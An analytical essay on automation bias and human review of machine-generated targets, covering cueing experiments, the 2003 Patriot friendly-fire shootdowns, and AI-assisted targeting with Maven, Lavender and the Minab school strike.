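If people follow wrong cues because all cues look equally certain, one remedy is to display how sure the machine is. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested this on active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29 of them. In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier, who had to decide whether it was friend or enemy. A box surrounded the figure, and in some blocks of trials a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed the machine's estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy. The estimate fluctuated and became more accurate as the figure approached.

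Gardony and colleagues expected the estimates to reduce errors. They found little evidence that the number of errors changed, but the kind of error did. With the plain box, soldiers were cautious about calling a clearly patterned figure an enemy, perhaps because their training emphasises avoiding friendly fire. For figures that started farther away, this caution disappeared when the estimates were displayed. About 18% of the soldiers' "enemy" answers for those figures were wrong with the box alone, compared with 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar. These percentages are imprecise, and the plausible ranges for the box and the dots overlap. Still, the soldiers seem to have relied on the machine most when the figure was far away, which is also when its estimate was least accurate.

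The experiment does not show whether displaying uncertainty helps, because the soldiers with bars and dots received both a friend-or-enemy estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, while those with the plain box received neither. A fairer test would compare an estimate shown with its uncertainty to the label "enemy" shown without any.

Alerts with more than two levels have had mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe added an intermediate warning for doubtful cases and found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, pilots responded to conflicts faster with the three-level alert when the flying task was easy, but slower when it was hard. They also cite a study by St. John and Manes in which similar information improved people's accuracy in a visual search when they had no second task. Operators can use a graded alert if they have time to interpret it, but may find it harder to read than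 a two-level alert when they are busy.

Disclosing the aid's reliability is easier, but a general warning is not enough. Warden and colleagues warned their students that the arrow could be wrong, but the students still made errors on 87% of the lookalike searches, by accepting the arrow's choice or in some other way. Nobody told them how often the arrow was right, and knowing might not have helped. The arrow was right on 83% of searches, while the students using it were right on about 76% overall. If all mistakes were equally serious, the best advice would have been to follow the arrow every time. A confirmation step makes sense because some mistakes are far more serious than others, and a reviewer cannot tell from an average reliability figure which cue is wrong.

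Another proposal is to have people commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. This suits a task such as labelling a single image, where the system can easily withhold its suggestion until the person has answered. It suits target cueing much less, because people would first have to search the whole scene unaided, and cues are meant to spare them that search. A partial version would have the machine show where to look but withhold the label until the reviewer has chosen one. The volunteers in the Air Force study could switch the cue boxes off and on, but See and colleagues do not report whether those who did so made better decisions.

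The reference picture has better support than any of these remedies, since students caught 43% of lookalikes with it. The reviewer can check the candidate against the picture, while a warning or a confidence bar only gives them a reason to check. But students with the picture were slower than students with no aid, which an organisation that introduced cueing for speed may not accept.

### Rare errors and simulated stakes

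Mistakes in these experiments harm no one, and it is hard to know which way that biases the results. Real consequences might make people check more carefully, but fatigue, time pressure and superiors who want an answer might make them check less carefully. Two of the Army studies give a rough idea of how hurrying can affect accuracy. In the 2022 version of the friend-or-enemy task, soldiers took an average of 15.7 seconds and misjudged 6.6% of the figures with the clearest camouflage. For the 2024 version, Gardony and colleagues added points and a small chance that the enemy would shoot first. The average time fell to 3.3 seconds, and the error rate for the clearest camouflage rose to 27%. Other details of the task changed too, so speed may not account for the whole increase.

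The experiments are also least informative about very reliable aids, the ones organisations most want to deploy. To collect enough data in an hour or two, researchers make the cue wrong often, on 17% of searches in one study and in 40% of cases in another. Even then, Warden says the small number of wrong cues leaves the whole literature short of statistical power. If an aid were wrong 1% of the time, about six in ten people in a 48-search experiment would never see it fail. An operator who used the same aid every day could go weeks without seeing an error, and a laboratory session cannot reproduce how that affects the operator's habit of checking.

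## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot crews worked in conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. They spent long, quiet watches with a system they had learned to trust, and had a minute or less to act when it indicated a threat. A person took the last step before each launch, but in the second case that person did not realise that the system would fire without further human action.

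### Approval in one mode, a veto in the other

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, where operators see each object in the air as a symbol on a screen. The software assigns the symbol by classifying the object based on its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

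John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to an earlier system called Safeguard. Safeguard was meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the Army could tolerate a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

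That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles. A ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complicated for an operator to direct step by step, and the Army left the war confident in the automatic mode. The evidence for that confidence was poor. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that official statistics credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, while a congressional report found that it had downed less than 9%.

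In automatic mode, the operator holds a veto instead of giving approval, so this mode is not strictly target cueing. Bode and Watts say operators have only a few seconds to use the veto. Even in semi-automatic mode, a Patriot operator has much less information than the aviators in the 1994 simulation, who could study a thermal image of each object for as long as they liked. The Patriot symbol shows only the software's conclusion. An operator who doubts it needs another source, such as an IFF reply, a second radar or a call to headquarters.

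### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, Kuwait time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to base from a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says the crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, got no answer and launched. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

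Several safeguards that might have saved the aircraft were already missing or faulty. The missile criteria in Patriot's software covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic.

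The crew could infer very little from the missing IFF reply, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder answers a query. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that encrypted IFF "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

The Ministry of Defence concluded that the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar risks being killed if it waits, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

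The Ministry of Defence does not say which mode the Patriot battery was in when it shot down the Tornado. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed a wrong track in semi-automatic mode. The Tornado shootdown fits that description, since the Patriot crew launched the missile. If the battery was in that mode, the approval step worked as designed, and the operators used it to approve the machine's mistake.

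### The F/A-18 and the failed second look

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Some units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre labelled the track as a missile too. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and decided it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the military investigation's finding that the matching reports made operators at all three sites "increasingly confident".

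There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding's *Machine Failing* cites an analysis by Theodore Postol of MIT, according to which Patriot radars that worked close together and followed the same aircraft could create "ghost tracks" resembling ballistic missiles. If that happened, the second battery's report only weakly confirmed the first, because the same interference could have produced both.

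The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as it had a launcher available. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing White. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Both accounts may describe the same order, since making the launchers ready caused the system to fire.

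Standby kept the system from firing by itself, but it did not provide a second check on the target because nobody had to say whether this particular track was an enemy missile. An officer might reasonably make launchers ready well before deciding to shoot, but here that removed the only barrier to carrying out a decision the software had already made. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. More scepticism about the track might not have helped, because the director apparently believed it was not yet time to decide.

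The Army later gave Patriot a feature called Weapon Safe to replace the improvised standby procedure. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that Weapon Safe blocks automatic firing in the same way, but operators must explicitly consent to engaging a track. That would have removed the confusion over the order on 2 April. The feature might not have saved White, because operators convinced that the missile was real could still have consented.

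### Nine enemy missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board rated Patriot's missile defence in the war a "substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period, and with some 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft.

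US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, but these made up 18% of the units' 11 engagements. The second figure is much higher because the base rate was low, with only nine enemy missiles to 41,000 friendly flights. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, half of its alarms would have been false.

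The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and its operators' trust in the software, suited a heavy missile attack. In such an attack, most tracks that look like missiles are missiles, and a crew that hesitates may let one through. The same procedures and trust are dangerous when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Training had not prepared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado for these conditions, because it concentrated on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms.

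Patriot's errors also endangered its own crews. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. Ding says pilots had come to fear flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

Bode and Watts quote a reporter who travelled with Patriot units and described screens that showed missiles where there were none and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. Crews may have correctly rejected many of these false alarms. The Board's public summary counts engagements but not rejected alarms, so readers can't tell from it how often the human check worked.

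### Boredom, trust and drill

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to a review by the Army Research Laboratory. Hawley, who led the Army's work on the problem, thinks it is unrealistic to ask anyone for sustained vigilance. Watching for something that almost never happens is hard mental work, and people have less reason to do it when the machine keeps being right. Automation leaves operators with less to do but more indicators to watch. When an alarm comes, they have to work out what is happening before they can intervene, and they have had little recent practice at running an engagement themselves.

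Still, inattention was probably not the main problem in either shootdown. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track and queried it, and on 2 April operators at three sites were exchanging reports. In both cases the operators saw the alarms but did not doubt them enough. Long quiet watches may have contributed by leaving crews with a poor sense of which friendly aircraft were nearby, but keeping crews more alert would not have solved the other problems. Ding notes that the Army called its review the "Patriot Vigilance Project" and that the review ended with a warning against blaming operators too much.

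Hawley's points about trust and training fit the two incidents better. The Army had taught crews to trust the system without question, and its board of inquiry criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". The board also found that training stressed rote drills over critical thinking. Crews qualified for duty by performing the drills correctly, so they, like the software, handled unusual situations poorly.

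The crews also lacked experience. After the 1991 war, the Army cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Its personnel system then reassigned them before they became proficient. Hawley says that reaching even a journeyman's level takes several years. Bode and Watts, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, report that the person who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

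A human was formally in control throughout. Systems such as Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term, so developers and users could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. Current US policy leaves the meaning of "appropriate" human judgment similarly flexible. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

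Bode and Watts propose a more demanding standard. Operators would have to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the machine's decisions. This standard is easier to test than "positive human control". Training alone would not meet it, since even an expert crew in the battery that shot down the Tornado would have lacked the wider air picture.

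Hawley had warned of many of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his account is not just hindsight. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. That seems generous, because a general warning about over-trust would fit many accidents. Hawley says that specialists in his field are good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make, but very weak at predicting when or how often.

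### The recommended reprimand

The Army's board recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand for not stopping the engagement of the F/A-18 after launch. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and the board decided that the evidence available at the time was enough to justify doing so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. He called the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias and argued that the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

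Hawley has the better argument. By his account, the director had not meant to launch anything. To save the F/A-18 while the missile was in the air, the director would have had to realise that the order had launched it, then reject a track that two batteries and the command centre had all accepted. Operators at the end of an automated process often take the blame for such failures, but a reprimand would not have fixed the procedure that allowed a "ready" order to cause a launch.

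Hawley does not say whether the director received the reprimand. In December 2004, a spokeswoman for US Central Command told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted" over the F/A-18 shootdown. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and that nobody had been charged or disciplined.

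### Organisation or software

Kahn and colleagues mainly emphasise how the Army organised its crews. They compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's ship-based air defence system, which has very similar functions. Either system can identify threats and leave the firing to a person, or fire unless a person intervenes. But Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. The Navy also warns sailors in training that IFF equipment may malfunction.

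The Navy's approach has not prevented disasters. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported a descending military aircraft. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches carry risks, especially when operators are under stress.

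Their evidence for the Navy's greater scepticism is also thin. The training manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so its warnings may partly be a reaction to that incident. The same passage tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if it gives no correct IFF reply and time is short, which is close to how the Patriot crew treated the Tornado.

A more recent Aegis case suggests that organisation does matter, but it also makes the Navy look less like a model to follow. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. This happened a week after the ship's carrier group entered the Red Sea and hours after the group first attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation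 Findings Released (Updated)* reports that investigators cited too little joint training between the cruiser and its carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser.

Ding looks for causes years or decades earlier, in how the military buys software. Contractors usually follow a "waterfall" process, in which they settle the requirements, then design, build and test the system in order. Operators get to try it near the end, when major changes are expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, told Ding that he had pushed unsuccessfully for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, crews had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper during a fight. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as a case of people misreading correct information, but Jaffe's story suggests that the display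 made the information easy to misread.

Ding emphasises faults that the Army already knew about. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected this nor told operators about it in training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, because they would have had too little time and information to overrule the system.

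The crews might have prevented both shootdowns. If a short delay would probably have corrected the Tornado's label, then training crews to hold their fire a little longer might have saved it, though waiting would have put them at some risk if the target had been a real missile. On 2 April, a director who had the batteries' mode in mind would presumably have given a different order. Better software could also have helped, with narrower missile criteria in the first case and an explicit consent step in the second.

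The two explanations also overlap. When an army does not tell its operators about a known fault, both procurement and training have failed, and Hawley criticises both. Neither explanation covers the missing IFF codes or the communications equipment still in transit. The 2026 friendly-fire shootdown in Kuwait cannot help decide between the two explanations without an established account of who fired and what their equipment showed.

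### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Someone outside the battery now made the decision, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask and get an answer. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

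Besides introducing Weapon Safe, the Army increased oversight of engagement decisions and added situations like those of 2003 to its training. Instructors now teach crews to query the system for evidence that confirms or contradicts its classification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army accepts that the system is not always right.

By 2017 the Army still had not made training substantially longer, and it still moved operators out of their jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley's team had tested training that used expert instructors and deliberate practice, and the results were positive. Units could afterwards acquire extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when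 the tests departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for.

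## AI-generated target lists in Gaza, Syria and Iran

A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide because a real missile would have hit them soon afterwards. Buildings don't move, so the time available to check each one on a bombing list depends mostly on how many targets commanders want and how many people they assign to check them. Software can make such lists much longer. The evidence about its use in Gaza, Syria and Iran is weaker than that on Patriot, because much of it comes from anonymous officials and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the deadliest case.

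### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, helicopters fired on a vehicle taking three farm labourers home from work. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian casualties, reports that software played a part in the attack. Most US surveillance that night was directed at the compound. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017, had supplied software that detects people and vehicles in drone video. The software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack.

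The evidence for the deaths is Barakat's testimony to the broadcaster NPR, and the US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. None of this shows what the software displayed to the commander, or how much the commander relied on it.

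If Manson's account is right, the software worked as intended by detecting a vehicle that people had overlooked. The mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat, because detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside. Ratches listed this problem, determining hostile intent, among the hardest for aided recognition. Software that finds more objects gives reviewers more chances to make this mistake, even if every detection is correct.

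According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson writes that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. Those figures do not separate misses from false alarms and may not apply to Barisha.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak early in the war, it had marked about 37,000 people, though the number depended on the detection threshold the army set.

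One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. For suspected junior militants, officers only had to check that the person was male, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The officers also said their superiors pressured them to produce more targets.

The officers said the army began to rely on the lists after staff checked a few hundred of Lavender's marks and found about 90% correct. If that rate held throughout, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. They said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. Checking that the person was male would not catch mistakes such as marking a policeman or a militant's brother.

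The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It told The Guardian that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

These accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but less over how targets were checked. Both could be accurate about the checking, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and how many targets they rejected, would be better evidence than either account.

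At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would need about six and a half weeks. That is a long time at the start of a war, but a large army could manage it. So if the 20-second figure is right, it reflects a decision about pace and staffing more than the length of the list.

### A target every 86 seconds

By 2026, Maven had grown from software that detects objects in video into a system for planning attacks. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a platform, built mainly by the data company Palantir, that combines drone video, satellite images, radar and documents on one map. A yellow box marks each detected object. Users can select an object, compare the aircraft and missiles available to attack it, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Language models,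 including Anthropic's Claude, help users query the data and look for patterns in it.

The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds.

Many people can review different targets at once, so a reviewer could have had more than 86 seconds to check each one. If $N$ people work in parallel around the clock, each person can spend $86.4N$ seconds on each target they review.

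| People reviewing at the same time | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 2,000 | 48 hours |

If three people must check every target in turn, each of them gets a third of the time shown.

Public accounts of the war do not give the number of reviewers. The figures of 20 and 2,000 come from a comparison that CSIS quotes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven had a targeting cell of roughly 20 people and matched the performance of the cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. These figures are not counts for Iran, but they show how widely the time per target could vary.

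The calculation also assumes that reviewers checked the targets on the day of the attack. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on The Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for years. If 20 people had worked through the 1,000 targets around the clock during the two weeks before the war, they could have spent almost seven hours on each. The first day's total is therefore weak evidence that reviewers rushed.

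The rest of the month may have been harder for reviewers, despite the slower pace, because they presumably had less time to prepare for targets that emerged during the fighting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the number of targets struck reached 13,000 by the one-month mark. That is about 410 a day after the first day, or one every three and a half minutes.

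Future rates could be much higher. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models, told Manson that language models speed up targeting fivefold, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. TechYes puts the resulting rate at up to 5,000 targets a day, or one every 17 seconds. An armed force would then need 100 people reviewing at all times to spend 29 minutes on each target, which 20 people could do at the earlier rate.

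CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence is that the interface lets people validate the AI's labels quickly, but that doesn't show how often they catch a wrong label.

The same article contains a better argument for this view. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could handle ten times as many targets and still study each one for longer than before.

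But this depends on keeping the staff. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each target gets 1% of the working time it used to get. Even if they use all of that time for analysis, each target gets only a third of the analysis time it got when analysis took up 3% of the work. Cukor's percentages are surely rough, and the exercise may not have matched the earlier cell in every respect. Still, an organisation has to choose whether to use each hour that software saves to check targets more carefully, attack more of them or employ fewer people.

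### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A local prosecutor gave a total of 156, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

The school was next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside it. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance.

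US military databases nevertheless kept listing the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. In March, officials told The New York Times that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*). They said outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake.

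A US official told the Associated Press, in a video carried by Dailymotion, that an analyst had identified the building as a school years earlier, but that this was not widely known across the agencies. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says that investigators blamed a missed note from an analyst and systems that did not exchange information. CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the targeting database.

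Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that the target-development platform warned that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war.

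If those sources are right, this is much stronger evidence of throughput pressure than the number of targets struck in a day. The system had a step that should have prompted someone to recheck the target, and commanders skipped it because rechecking would have taken time. It would be useful to know how many other targets carried the same warning. If most of them did, the warning would not have singled out the school, and rechecking every flagged target would have made the first day's list much shorter.

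The commanders may have had a reason to hurry. A naval base's crews and boats can leave once a war has begun, so the target could have lost some of its military value if they had waited. That would be a reason to re-check old entries months earlier, especially as officials had been compiling the targets for years. It does not justify attacking a site on information that nobody had confirmed for a decade.

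### When the reviewer and the machine use the same data

A confirmation step reduces errors only if the reviewer has some way of noticing them. Suppose the machine proposes a wrong target with probability $p$, and the reviewer approves a wrong proposal with probability $q$. The chance that a proposal is both wrong and approved is then

$$p \times q$$

$q$ may be small if the reviewer has separate evidence, such as a recent photograph. But if the machine proposes a building because a database lists it as a barracks, and the reviewer confirms it by checking the same database, $q$ is close to 1 whenever the entry is wrong. This can happen even when the reviewer is careful, because they could spend an hour comparing the proposal with the entry and find that they match.

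If 20 of 1,000 proposed targets come from stale database entries, a reviewer who checks recent imagery and spots 90% of these errors will approve two of them. A reviewer who relies on the database will approve all 20, and so will a second and a third reviewer who use the same source. These reviewers could still catch other mistakes, such as wrongly copied coordinates, but their approval of the stale entries only makes those targets look better supported than they are, much as the second Patriot battery's report did in 2003.

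This weakens a common defence of military targeting, that each target passes through several stages of review. The New York Times reports that many officers across several agencies would have been responsible for verifying the data used at Minab. Several stages are valuable if reviewers at each one use different evidence or consider different questions, but otherwise additional officers mostly add delay.

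Other evidence existed. TechYes notes that the school was listed online and its playgrounds were visible in satellite images. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the United States had not checked this target with the Israeli military before the strike. Israel might have had newer information, but it might also have been using the same old files.

The problem is older than AI. In May 1999, an American bomber sent to strike a Yugoslav military supply office in Belgrade hit the Chinese embassy instead, killing three people. George Tenet, then the director of central intelligence, told Congress that the databases used to check the target did not contain the embassy's correct location. Reviewers had looked for sensitive buildings nearby and found none on record. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

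That case supports the view that human targeting was never as careful as critics of AI imply. It also gave the military a clear example, 27 years before Minab, of a review that failed because its database was out of date.

### Maven's part and the human decision

It is still unclear what Maven did with the entry for the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. Pentagon officials say Maven does not independently select targets and that human commanders decide on strikes. These statements could both be true if Maven ranked or recommended a site that was already in the database and a person then approved it.

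The public evidence for a language-model error is weak, although some early coverage focused on Claude. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets, although it works with Maven. Just Security says the preliminary inquiry was considering whether human analysts, an AI-assisted targeting system or both had caused the error, and that officials thought an AI cause unlikely. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

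Palantir may well be right if "at fault" means that the software malfunctioned. The technology historian Kevin Baker takes a broader view in a Guardian article that TechYes quotes. He writes that "A chatbot did not kill those children", and blames the people who failed to update a database and those who built a system that worked so fast. His view seems more useful. A slower process could also have hit the school, as Belgrade shows, but a faster one works through more outdated entries before anyone finds the first mistake.

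David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His is an outsider's opinion, though it fits what the Pentagon says about its procedures. Even if he is right, that rules out almost no explanation of the strike. The difficult questions are what that person could see, whether the warning about old intelligence reached them, and whether they could have delayed the attack.

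The Pentagon's inquiry could answer these questions, but its findings have been with US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, since April. A US official told CNN that the findings were delayed for further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. The official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage, but another source said both could have been done at the same time.

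Senators demanded the findings in the summer, but the Pentagon had not released them when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November. According to Airwars, as of June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the naval base. President Trump has said he doubts a conclusive report is possible. EconoTimes reports that a United Nations mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Pentagon has not publicly held any individual responsible, so it is not yet clear whether blame for Minab will fall on the person who approved the target, the commanders who skipped the warnings or the people who maintained the database.

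### Whether faster targeting protects civilians

Supporters of systems like Maven say the technology protects civilians as well as helping win wars. Before such systems, analysts could not watch all the video that drones collected, and they sometimes carried printouts between terminals that could not exchange data. CSIS says that Maven shows the positions of friendly forces and civilians in the same interface as the target. Speed also matters when a missile launcher is about to fire or move. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was "critical" to protecting civilians in war.

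These benefits are plausible. The missed note about Minab shows what can go wrong when systems do not share information, and better integration might have saved the school. But there is little evidence about outcomes to support the case. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that commanders mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. That could lead to enough additional strikes to kill more civilians in total, even if each strike were safer.

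Airwars has tried to measure the effect in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny, the Airwars figures cover the two years on either side of that date.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

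Deaths tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the first period had only 64 strikes, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Policy changed at about the same time. In March 2017, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who had headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for targeting "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Any of these changes could have increased strikes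 and deaths without AI.

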